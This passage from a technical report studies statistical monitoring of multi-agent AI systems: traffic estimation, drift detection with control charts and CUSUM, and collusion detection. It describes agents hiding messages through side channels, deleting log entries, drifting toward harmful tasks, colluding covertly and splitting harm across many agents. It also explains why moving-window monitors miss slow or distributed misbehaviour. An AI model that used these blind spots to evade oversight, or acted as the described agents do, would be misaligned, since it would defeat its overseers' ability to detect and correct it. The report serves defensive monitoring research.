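| 8 | (80 + 1,440) / 80 = 19 |
| 72 | (720 + 1,440) / 144 = 15 |
| 648 | (6,480 + 1,440) / 720 = 11 |

A large ε keeps the estimate near the baseline, and a longer record (a larger *T*) moves it towards the data. Because it is hard to know in advance how much to trust a baseline, Hou and colleagues re-estimate ε for each link from the data in every round.

The starting point matters because EM can settle on a poor answer. Suppose all three agents in the example write to each other, and A then starts sending B 30 messages an hour instead of 10. The smallest change that explains the new totals is an increase on that one link, so step 1 recovers it exactly. If the procedure started from the baseline instead, then ignoring the prior's effect, it would estimate about 28 messages for that link and be off by about two on each of the other five.

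To make the calculation feasible, the method treats the three kinds of totals as if they came from different hours. But a message from A to B appears in both agents' totals, so the update can count it two or three times. The method also loses the covariances that would distinguish the ring from the other pattern.

If the three agents switched from writing to everyone to writing in a ring, step 2 would still divide A's 20 messages equally between B and C, as in the baseline. The same would happen with every other total, so the estimates would not change and the switch would raise no alarm. An intermediate total could reveal it. For example, a relay that served only the links from A to B and from B to C would carry 20 messages an hour before the switch and 40 afterwards.

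### Is the deviation more than estimation error?

The estimated rates will usually fit the data better than the baseline does, because the procedure adjusts them to the data. A *likelihood-ratio test* checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

ψ = 2 × [log-likelihood with the estimated rates − log-likelihood with the baseline rates]

The full method does the same with the posterior density, which combines the likelihood with the prior. If nothing has changed and there is plenty of data, ψ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *P*² − *P* degrees of freedom, one for each link. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 12.6 for three agents and 113 for ten.

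This threshold is valid only if the model is approximately right. Hou and colleagues argue that their simplifications distort both likelihoods in similar ways, so the errors largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If they don't, the real false-positive rate could be far from 5%. The test also produces one result for the whole network, so an investigator still has to find which links changed.

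### Results on simulated networks, botnets and taxis

Hou and colleagues simulated networks of ten senders and recipients with two intermediate points, each measuring the total traffic on seven links. About half of the 200 trials contained an anomaly, either extra traffic on some links or a hidden participant.

With 100 periods of data, the method was highly accurate even when it observed no link directly. The same EM procedure without the prior had low accuracy unless it observed more than 80% of the links. With 20% of the links observed, the version without the prior raised an alarm in every trial, a competing method, Traffic and Anomaly Map, did about as well as guessing, and the full method was nearly perfect, taking about 19 seconds per trial.

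However, a much simpler check, comparing the number of messages in the network with its baseline, would probably have revealed nearly all of these anomalies too. The extra traffic added an average of 13.5 messages per period to networks that normally carried about 102. Over 100 periods that is 1,350 additional messages, when chance variation in the total is only about 100. The paper does not make this comparison, and none of its simulations tests a change that leaves the totals the same.

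The second test used CTU-13, a set of 13 recordings of university network traffic that include *botnets* (groups of computers under an attacker's control). The researchers limited the network to between 53 and 3,031 ordinary users' machines. The detector received hourly totals, ten intermediate totals and direct observations of 20% of the links.

It detected the botnet in all 13 recordings, including one in which botnet traffic used only five links. With the botnet traffic removed, it raised a false alarm on one of the 13. Because there were so few recordings, the true recall could be as low as 75% and the true false-positive rate as high as 36%.

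The recording that caused the false alarm was by far the longest, at 68 hours. Traffic may have varied between day and night, and the longer recording may have given the test enough data to reject a model with constant rates. This is more likely than Hou and colleagues' explanation that the recording had far more nodes than the others. In their data, it had 333 nodes, while another recording had 3,031 and caused no false alarm.

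Computing time also grows quickly with the number of nodes. A network of 200 took about a minute, and the network of 3,031 took more than 15 hours.

The third test used 150 days of totals for New York taxi rides across 18 neighbourhoods, from January to May 2014. Green taxis are not normally allowed to pick up passengers in lower Manhattan, so the researchers treated yellow taxis as the baseline and green taxis as the anomaly. At all 11 levels of direct observation, from none of the links to all of them, the detector correctly decided whether green taxis were present.

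With 70% of the links observed, it also found 52 of the 56 routes that green taxis used, with five false alarms. Three of the four missed routes began in an area that includes Roosevelt Island, where green taxis are allowed to pick up passengers, and the fourth had only 11 rides in 150 days. Because the detector could see most of the routes directly, this result doesn't show how well the method locates anomalies from totals alone.

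### Would the assumptions hold for AI agents?

There appears to be no published test of this model on AI agents, so using it to monitor them is only a proposal. Research on inferring which agents communicate has tended to use much richer data. For example, *Illusion* (2026) studies an attacker who tries to infer the links from the content of agents' messages.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because agents answer each other and pass work on. If A always writes to C and C always forwards the message to B, A's sent total and B's received total rise and fall together. Anyone estimating traffic from covariances would then wrongly infer that A writes to B.

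Conversations also make message totals vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose two agents exchange an average of 900 messages a day in batches of nine. If the batches are independent, the standard deviation is 90, but a Poisson model of individual messages gives 30, so an ordinary busy day could look like a three-sigma event. Counting conversations instead of messages would reduce this error.

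*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests that agents sent to models on a commercial agent platform over two weeks. Tasks in which requests typically form a chain accounted for 77.6% of the requests, and the busiest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1%. Messages between agents, which these data do not include, are likely to show similar patterns, so a few long sessions could make up most of a total.

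The rates also varied by time of day. Zheng and colleagues found that requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, although tasks that agents started automatically were spread more evenly over the day. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) reports that traffic burstiness varies significantly between types of AI service and is pronounced for web-search agents. A company could use a separate baseline for each role and hour of the day, but it would then have less data for each baseline.

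Getting a baseline for every link is even harder. The invented company's 1,000 agents have 999,000 possible links, and the company would need to have observed each one at some point to learn its normal rate. Because the agents in a role are copies, the company could instead log every message for a short time and estimate a rate for each of the 25 combinations of sender role and recipient role. This is far more practical, but a change between two particular agents might not be noticeable in the average for their roles.

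The company also needs to count messages in a way that fits the model. If an agent sends one message to four others, the company should count four sent messages so that the sent and received totals match. It should treat a planner that reads messages and writes new ones as both a sender and a recipient, because only a relay that passes messages on unchanged can be an intermediate point.

Finally, the totals have to cover the channel the agents use. The simulations with a hidden participant are encouraging for detecting an unregistered agent that writes to known agents, but only because the known agents' totals included its messages. Notes in a shared file would not appear in the totals. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an internal store of software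 packages, which a count of ordinary messages between agents would have missed.

### When records are missing from the totals

If some messages are missing from the totals themselves, the correction depends on why they are missing. *Missing data and cluster graphs* (2026), following Rubin (1976), defines data as *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing may depend on what the monitor has observed but not on the missing value itself. Suppose a recorder loses 5% of messages in quiet hours and 20% in busy hours, regardless of content or sender. A company that knows these loss rates can estimate the true counts by dividing the quiet-hour counts by 0.95 and the busy-hour counts by 0.8.

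Data can also be missing by design. If the company saves storage by logging a random tenth of all messages, it can estimate the totals by multiplying the logged counts by ten. These estimates are right on average but unreliable for small counts. A link that carried ten messages has a 35% chance of leaving none in the log, which makes the estimate zero. The agents must also be unable to tell which messages the company will log, or they could behave differently when they know they aren't being recorded.

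Neither correction works when a record is missing because of what the agent did. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (2016) gives the example of a salary survey in which people with low incomes are less likely to answer. The average of the answers is then too high, and collecting more answers in the same way does not fix it.

Suppose a refund agent sends 100 ordinary messages through the gateway and ten messages to an accomplice by another route. The gateway's log contains 100 messages whether the agent sent none, ten or 1,000 by the other route. The company cannot estimate the number of hidden messages by scaling up the number of ordinary ones, because the ratio between them is unknown.

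*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that some cases of this kind can be solved with a model of what caused the gaps. For the salary survey, the model might describe how income affects people's willingness to answer. For an agent that hides messages on purpose, it would have to describe how the agent decides what to hide, and the agent could change its method.

A second record is more useful. In the three-agent example, suppose A deletes ten messages to B from its log. The three logs then add up to 50 messages sent and 60 received, so at least one log must be wrong. If B also deletes those ten messages from its log, both totals are 50 and the discrepancy disappears. To detect that, the company needs a count that neither agent can alter, such as the relay's.

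## Updating the baseline as agents change

An old baseline causes false alarms once agents have changed for legitimate reasons. But if the company keeps updating the baseline to avoid false alarms, misbehaviour that develops slowly can become part of it.

### What makes agents change

Memory is the best-studied cause of change in agents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that stored lessons from harmless tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task. The underlying models did not change. The study measured how many harmful tasks the agents then carried out in a web browser. The control replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

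| Model | Before storing lessons | With lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons, rather than the longer prompts, caused most of the increase. The lessons showed the agents how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. When agents also stored examples of refusals, they carried out fewer harmful tasks but refused more harmless ones. An agent can therefore drift towards misbehaviour even if nobody attacks it and none of its memories are harmful.

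This kind of change can be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the safety of one agent that accumulated memories stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed.

An agent's behaviour can also change with its context, the text the model is given during a run. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. The newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

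Those takeovers all continued the same recorded run, and a second simulation, set in an emergency department, suggested the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, a company that replaces a model but keeps the old model's history may also keep the drift.

Evidence about tools is thinner. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) names tools, document retrieval and model updates as sources of drift but does not measure their effects. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) points out that software often assembles a prompt from memory, search results, tool outputs and other agents' messages, and that information can get lost between these components while each one reports success. The paper proposes two measures of how closely prompts and replies depend on each other, but does not test whether either detects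 drift.

A company that rents its model may not know when the provider changes it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression, distillation into another model and system prompt edits as possible changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes at 189 access points run by ten providers. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply.

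The method flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per access point per year. All but three affected models with public weights, and none of OpenAI's 19 access points showed a change. No provider confirmed any of the changes, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

Agents can also change one another. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how plans and findings spread through a team's shared records. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) planted a phrase in a simulated group, and agents with the phrase in memory repeated it about 80% of the time.

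### "Agent Drift" is a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cuts the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6% and becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, not from deployed agents.

According to the paper's methods section, Rath simulated the workflows, and the observation windows of up to 18 months are in simulated time. The limitations section is misleading because it refers to these windows and to data from financial services as if Rath had monitored real companies. The figures depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents drift, so a company cannot use them to estimate how quickly its own agents will change.

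Of the evidence above, only the data from Chauvin and colleagues come from deployed systems. A company would need its own records to learn how fast its agents normally drift.

### How a control chart works

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves a set range. Walter Shewhart described the method for manufacturing in a 1931 book. The chart has a centre line and two limits:

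centre line = μ

limits = μ ± kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measurement over a reference window. The number *k* controls sensitivity, and a chart with *k* = 3 has "three-sigma" limits.

Suppose the invented company's refund agents average 6.0 tool calls per run, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.2. With *k* = 3, the limits are 5.4 and 6.6. If the daily averages are independent and follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them, or about one day a year, will fall outside the limits by chance.

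The reference window can be fixed or moving. A fixed window might cover the first 100 days and stay the same from then on. A moving window covers the last *w* readings, so the centre line and limits change every day.

AWS recommends calculating the baseline over a moving window, because a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually trigger flags every day. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

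Short windows produce more false alarms because they give unreliable estimates of the standard deviation. According to a formula in Helm and colleagues' paper, a three-sigma chart based on the last seven daily readings gives a false alarm on 3.1% of days, or about once a month. With 200 readings, the rate is 0.3%. A company that wants a weekly window should therefore take readings more often than once a day.

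### Fixed and moving charts in a simulated group

Helm and colleagues apply control charts to a whole group of agents at once. Their method reduces the group's behaviour to one number at each step:

1. Ask every agent the same set of questions and convert its answers into vectors.
2. Calculate how much the answers differ between every pair of agents and times, and place each agent at each time on a map where similar answers lie close together.
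3. Compare the positions of the whole group at each time with its positions at every other time. Use these differences to place each time on a line, so that each time gets one number.
4. Plot the numbers on a control chart.

In the main simulation, five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, each with its own memory database. The simulation used 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time, such as whether a share price was up. Each agent began with the answers to different questions and learned the rest by asking the others.

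Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their answers did much better, so a group had to keep changing to work properly.

The fixed chart used steps 100 to 300 as its reference window. The readings drifted below its lower limit, so it raised repeated alarms although no agent was misbehaving. The readings stayed mostly within the limits of a moving chart based on the last 200 steps.

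The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of proper answers. When it switched abruptly, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it switched gradually, the limits moved with the readings and the chart raised few alarms. Even so, the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the abrupt switch, when it had partly recovered.

To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications of each of three conditions: no bad agent, a fast change and a slow change. Using a language model for all of them would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple program that looks up stored answers and repeats the planted phrase 80% of the time. The program behaved much like the language model in a direct comparison. The slow change caused fewer alarms than the fast one at two, three and five sigma. At five sigma, its alarm rate was almost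 the same as with no bad agent.

They also used the program to simulate groups of 100 to 100,000 agents, running each configuration 30 times with bad agents and 30 times without. In one configuration, 100 bad agents joined a group of 100,000 in which each agent had about 1,000 contacts. The planted phrase reached the memories of 57% of the other agents, but the chart raised alarms at 0.65 times the rate it did in the matching runs without bad agents.

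That ratio doesn't mean that bad agents make a chart quieter. In several other configurations, the comparison rests on four alarms or fewer, so chance has a large effect. The chart did detect some contamination when there were 50 questions instead of 500. A single bad agent contaminated the whole group in that setting, and the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in groups of 1,000 or more.

The large simulations were easier than real monitoring in one respect. In groups of more than 100 agents, the monitor questioned a panel of 100 that always included a bad agent. If 100 of 100,000 agents are bad, a random panel of 100 includes any of them only about 10% of the time.

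The method also needs changes before it can run on live data. Helm and colleagues built their map from the whole simulation, so each reading depended partly on what happened later. A live monitor would have to build the map from a reference period and then keep it unchanged, and any misbehaviour in that period would distort the map.

### What Helm and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

They prove three results about control charts:

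- After a sudden, lasting shift, a moving chart is more likely than usual to raise an alarm only while its window still contains readings from before the shift. After *w* readings, it treats the new behaviour as normal.
- A moving chart can miss a harmful change if the change is slow enough. Given enough bad agents, and up to a maximum size of change, the alarm rate can stay as close as desired to the ordinary false-alarm rate.
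- A fixed chart is almost certain to raise a false alarm after a legitimate shift that is larger than its limits allow, provided that it had a long reference period.

The first result makes failing to act on an alarm more serious, because a chart with a weekly window gives no further warning about a change after the first week.

Helm and colleagues combine the other two results into a "learning-security tradeoff" theorem. They also state in the theorem that a fixed chart detects harmful drift, but their proof does not cover this claim, which is true only of drift large enough to cross the fixed limits.

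The second result also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that when no agent misbehaves, readings are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation violates this assumption, and a company whose agents satisfied it would have little need for a moving window. They say the result extends to some kinds of dependent data, but with a more complicated proof. They also assume, rather than derive, how bad answers affect the number on the chart.

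Finally, they conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. This is plausible for a monitor that tracks a single number, since a good change and a bad one can move the number by the same amount. It is less clear whether the conjecture holds for a monitor with more information.

In Helm and colleagues' simulation, the correct answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed. They did not test a fixed chart of accuracy on those 40 alone, but once the agents had learned the answers, it would probably have revealed the planted phrase without penalising the agents for learning new answers to the other ten.

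The invented company could make the same distinction. The number of tool calls in a refund run may change with every update, so its baseline must be adjustable. The share of payments with no matching order should stay near zero whatever the agents learn, so the company can monitor it with a fixed limit.

### Why a moving window misses a steady trend

A short calculation shows how badly a moving window can fail. Suppose a measurement rises by the same amount, *b*, at every step, with no random variation. The monitor compares each new value with the *w* values before it:

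1. The mean of those values equals the value halfway through the window, (*w* + 1)/2 steps ago. The new value is therefore *b*(*w* + 1)/2 above the mean.
2. The standard deviation of *w* equally spaced values is *b*√(*w*(*w* + 1)/12).
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the new value's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = √(3(*w* + 1)/*w*)

For *w* = 200, z is about 1.74, so a two-sigma limit never raises an alarm. The slope *b* cancels out, so a steep rise is no easier to detect than a gentle one.

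For example, suppose an agent looks up 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 records per run on seven successive days, and 17 on the eighth. The first seven days have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the eighth day is 1.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the count rises twice as fast, from 10 to 22 over the seven days and then to 24, the eighth day is still 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, because the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double.

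Real measurements vary at random, so some will cross the limits by chance. If the window is long and the variation is independent and normally distributed, a steady rise of any slope puts at most about 0.7% of readings outside three-sigma limits. With daily readings, that is at most about one alarm every 140 days, compared with one every 370 days without a trend. An investigator could easily dismiss such an alarm as false.

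The AWS guidance presents behavioural baselines as a way to catch gradual changes, such as a slowly rising rate of cases passed to humans. A simple moving average with two-sigma or three-sigma limits would be poor at catching these. Amazon's own tool uses machine learning to set its limits and may behave differently.

### Adding up small deviations

The remedy is to keep a fixed reference beside the moving one and add up deviations from it. The standard method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. At each step, the monitor updates a running total:

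S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the new reading's distance from the fixed reference, in standard deviations. The *allowance* k is a small amount subtracted at each step so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. (This k is different from the one that sets a control chart's limits.) The total S starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long quiet period does not offset a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a chosen level. To detect decreases, it keeps a second total that uses −z.

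Suppose the allowance is 0.25, the alarm level is 8, and a lasting change raises a measurement by 0.5 standard deviations. The total then grows by an average of 0.25 per step, which would take it to 8 in about 32 steps. Random variation shortens the average time to an alarm to about 29 steps.

The table compares this CUSUM with a fixed upper limit at three sigma. The comparison applies to independent, normally distributed readings with an accurately known baseline. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

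| Lasting increase, in standard deviations | Average steps to alarm, three-sigma limit | Average steps to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects the small shift more than five times as fast as the simple limit, which is slightly quicker for the large shift. CUSUM also detects steady trends. If a measurement rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day with no random variation, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 65. A fixed three-sigma limit takes about 300 days, and a moving chart with two-sigma limits never raises an alarm.

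The main drawback of CUSUM is that it also accumulates deviations caused by legitimate changes. If refund agents learn to ask for more evidence and their runs become half a standard deviation longer, CUSUM raises an alarm as quickly as it would if misbehaviour had lengthened them by the same amount. Someone then has to find out whether the cause was misbehaviour or a legitimate change.

Using a moving reference for CUSUM would avoid many of these alarms but would largely defeat its purpose because, as Helm and colleagues point out, the total would grow only while the change was entering the window. They suggest running a moving CUSUM alongside a moving control chart, since one may detect a change that the other misses. Running both would help, but neither method keeps a permanent record of how the agents used to behave.

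CUSUM also requires an accurate reference. The mean of 30 daily readings is typically wrong by about 0.18 standard deviations, which could use up most of an allowance of 0.25. With 100 readings, the typical error falls to 0.1. Even with a perfect reference, CUSUM does not reliably detect shifts smaller than its allowance.

Readings from agents may also depend on one another, because earlier interactions affect later ones through memory and feedback. Xie recommends methods that allow for this. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adds that classical alarm levels often rely on a known or simple distribution of normal readings, which is impractical for text produced by language models. Its alternative accumulates evidence like winnings from a series of bets that a change has occurred. The bets are set up so that large winnings are unlikely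 if nothing has changed.

Results on language models show that CUSUM needs careful tuning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, the rule detected drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measurement detected drift in 11 of the 18 Llama conversations and 16 of the 18 Gemma conversations. But among conversations that had not drifted, it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

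A company should expect to adjust its monitoring settings for each model, but it may not need examples of failures to do so. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes CUSUM alarms based on monitors that learn only from healthy runs.

### Separating shared change from individual change

The company can avoid many of the false alarms that a fixed reference causes by keeping one CUSUM for the group's daily median and a separate one for each agent's gap from that day's median.

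Suppose that over 180 days the complaints agents' median rises steadily from 12 record lookups per run to 15, because the company now sells more products. Over the same period, one agent's lookups rise from 12 to 21, so the gap between it and the median grows from 0 to 6. If the gap normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4.45, a gap of 6 is 1.35 standard deviations, which would not stand out on any one day. Without random variation, a CUSUM with the settings above would raise an alarm after 80 days, when the gap was still below 3.

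The other agents' gaps would stay near zero, so growth in the product range would not set off their alarms. The reference for the gap can therefore stay fixed much longer than a reference for the number of lookups. Agents with separate memories will still drift apart somewhat, and 200 separate totals will produce about two false alarms a week at these settings.

If bad behaviour spreads from one agent to most of the others, the group median moves towards that agent and the gap between them shrinks. The group's CUSUM is then a better warning than the agent's gap from the median.

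### When to replace the baseline

A recorded change of model is the clearest reason to start a new baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the company then suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and recent data, test the agent again, and build a new baseline from the tests. The agent would return to service only if it passed. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers.

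Suspending all 200 refund agents would stop refunds. The invented company could instead give the new model to 20 agents first. Those 20 would do 7,000 runs in a week, enough to build a separate baseline while the other 180 continued under the old baseline.

The company also needs to check that the new behaviour is acceptable before it becomes the norm. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving both versions the same requests and calculating the share for which the outcome differs:

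D = P(outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version)

The outcome is a category, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a human or authorising an action. Suppose the company replays 500 saved refund requests in a test environment and 40 have a different outcome under the new version, so D, the share of outcomes that changed, is 8%. Reviewers can't tell from that figure alone whether the new version is better or worse, but the replay shows which 40 cases to read. If the old version passed 30 of them to a human and the new one pays them automatically, the company should find out why before it accepts the change. D doesn't count changes within a category, such as a larger refund, so the company should compare amounts as well.

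These tests should include the memories and history that the agent will have when deployed. Menon and colleagues found that a model that behaves well with an empty memory may still continue the drift of the model it replaces.

The company could use Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test to detect changes that a provider does not announce. The test would cost about $0.14 a year per access point at GPT-4.1's prices. It works only where the provider returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that this was the case for 23% of the access points they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. If the test indicates a change, the company can label all later runs as a new version and review them in the same way.

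When an agent's behaviour drifts gradually, no version change marks when a new baseline should begin. The company could review the baseline every month, but someone should read a sample of recent runs before approving a new one. If the system replaces the baseline automatically each month, the fixed reference becomes a moving window, and slow misbehaviour can again become part of the norm. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a new baseline, because the behaviour that caused it may be what the monitor is meant to find.

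Even careful reviewers can approve too much change over time. If six successive updates each raise the average refund by half a standard deviation, each may look reasonable, but together they raise it by three standard deviations. The company should therefore keep the first approved baseline and compare each new baseline with both the first and the previous one.

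## Detecting coordinated misbehaviour when each agent looks ordinary

Comparing agents one at a time can fail when many of them misbehave together. Each agent may do so little harm that its own figures stay normal, or so many agents may misbehave that their behaviour becomes the norm.

### Harm divided into small shares

Suppose an attacker uses the invented company's complaints agents to copy 4,000 customer records in a day. If one agent does all the copying, its lookups rise from 12 to 92 per run and its robust z-score is 18. If each of the 200 agents copies 20 records, its average rises by only 0.4 lookups per run, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

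The group's median also rises by 0.4, about half a standard deviation of its normal day-to-day variation. A CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, would take about four weeks to detect a lasting rise of that size, but the copying takes one day.

The records the agents opened are more revealing. One agent might open 20 records without a matching complaint because of typing errors or linked accounts. If the agents together open 4,000 such records, covering the customer list evenly and without repeats, coincidence is no longer plausible. But the company can see this pattern only if it pools the agents' logs.

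### When most of the group misbehaves

Suppose instead that some complaints agents make 34 lookups per run while honest ones make 12, with a MAD of 3 in both groups. The monitor computes its baseline from all 200 agents.

| Bad agents out of 200 | Group median | Score of a typical bad agent | Score of a typical honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.6 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| 120 | 29.7 | 0.3 | −1.4 |

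With 20 bad agents, the median barely moves and a threshold of 3 catches most of them. With 120, the median falls among the bad agents, so honest agents look more unusual than bad ones. A more robust statistic would not solve this, because you can't tell which cluster is honest from the lookup counts alone.

A bad majority can form through the influence of a single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which one persuasive adversary in a debate between agents shifted more than 30% of the group towards a false answer.

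The company therefore needs a baseline from outside the group. Against a fixed baseline with a median of 12 and a MAD of 3, a typical bad agent scores 4.9 however many others misbehave. The company must have recorded this baseline before the misbehaviour began. A legitimate update that raised every agent's lookups would also set off the alarms.

To distinguish the effects of a model update from a bad habit spreading between agents, the company could keep a reference group of 20 complaints agents on the same model version as the rest, but with separate memories and no contact with them. An update would change both groups, while a habit that spread through shared notes would change only the main one. If the new model itself is defective, both groups have the defect and only the fixed baseline reveals it, so the company should have both a reference group and a fixed baseline.

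### Evidence that exists only at group level

Some evidence of coordination comes from how agents' actions fit together. The examples below come from the invented fleet, and each could have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared targets | Twelve refund agents pay the same bank account in one week | The account belongs to a business that orders a lot |
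| Matching times | Thirty agents export data within two minutes | A scheduled job started them all |
| Complementary actions | Forty agents open different parts of the customer list, with no overlap | The company assigns customers by surname |
| Similar wording | Several agents justify unrelated refunds with the same odd sentence | The agents share a model and a prompt |
| Dependence between agents | Whenever agent 17 rejects a claim, agent 18 soon approves it | Customers try again after a refusal |

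*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends screening prices, bids, allocations and resource use for suspiciously stable patterns, and checking tool-call arguments and memory writes as well as messages.

Another approach is to measure the harm to the shared task. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define collusion by the loss it causes:

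loss = F(honest outcome) − F(outcome with the suspected group's choices)

F measures how well the whole team did. In the experiments, agents sometimes planned in text to collude but then chose actions that were not collusive. A monitor that only read messages would overstate the harm in those cases. The loss in F compared with honest behaviour misses collusion that hardly affects the result. Calculating it also requires a good estimate of the honest outcome, which is easier to get in a simulation than in a real deployment.

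### A test with up to 10,000 identities

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested whether an online service can detect a group of clients that together map out how it works. Each client makes a few valid requests, and the attackers combine what they learn. The monitor sees requests and responses at the service's gateway but not the clients' instructions or messages to each other. The clients were simple scripts, not language-model agents, and each made three requests to a simulated public service.

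Four kinds of innocent traffic served as controls:

- a crowd asking for the same popular items
- legitimate use of diagnostic pages
- independent users exploring widely
- bulk jobs making many repetitive requests

These controls make the test harder, since a detector can't assume that wide exploration or high volume means an attack. The researchers trained the detectors on two of the seven attacks. The other five varied the pace and mix of requests or hid attackers among ordinary users. The researchers ran each of the 11 kinds of traffic ten times at each of four sizes, for 440 runs.

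Their hybrid detector scores batches of up to 64 requests by averaging three signals: a hand-weighted measure of systematic exploration, the likelihood that the traffic came from a known attack rather than normal use, and a graph measure of how the identities divide the service's resources. Hybrid CUSUM accumulates this score over time, while a simpler CUSUM accumulates only the likelihood signal. The researchers set the thresholds on 299 separate benign runs, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%.

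The table shows the share of attack runs detected. The zeros follow from the overall detection rates.

| Identities | CUSUM on likelihood alone | Hybrid CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| 10,000 | 57.1% | 85.7% |

Hybrid CUSUM raised no false alarms in the 40 innocent runs with 10,000 identities, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 9%. The improvement with size may come more from the number of requests than from the number of identities. Ten identities made 30 requests in total, while 10,000 made 30,000, so the detector had far more evidence to add up. A company with 200 agents that each make thousands of requests might therefore do better than the table suggests, but the experiment did not test this.

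New attacks were much harder to detect. A separate likelihood detector, which did not adjust for the amount of traffic or accumulate its scores, caught all 80 runs of the two familiar attacks but only 6 of the 200 runs of the five new ones. Hybrid CUSUM caught 39 of the 80 familiar runs and 43 of the 200 new ones.

The researchers also removed each signal in turn from the hybrid detector without accumulation and compared the versions by *AUROC* (also called AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

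Removing the graph signal raised AUROC from 0.674 to 0.842. Recall at the chosen threshold rose from 8.2% to 28.9%, with one false alarm in 160 innocent runs. Tavakkoli and colleagues attribute this to their hand-built graph measures and do not conclude that graphs are useless. Still, a company can't assume that adding a graph of its agents will improve detection. The result also shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.842 can still miss seven attacks in ten at a strict threshold.

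### Covert collusion between agents with different owners

When several companies' agents share a marketplace, no company can inspect the others' models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of supplier agents that secretly agree who will win each round of bidding. They might signal to each other through wording, formatting, timing or tool use, so that every bid looks normal on its own.

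The monitor in this proposal sees the messages, tool calls and timing of some of the agents. It knows the task but cannot read the models' weights, activations or private prompts. It tests two hypotheses:

- H₀: the agents are not colluding, and their activity follows the distribution found in honest episodes.
- H₁: some of the agents are colluding, and their activity follows a different distribution.

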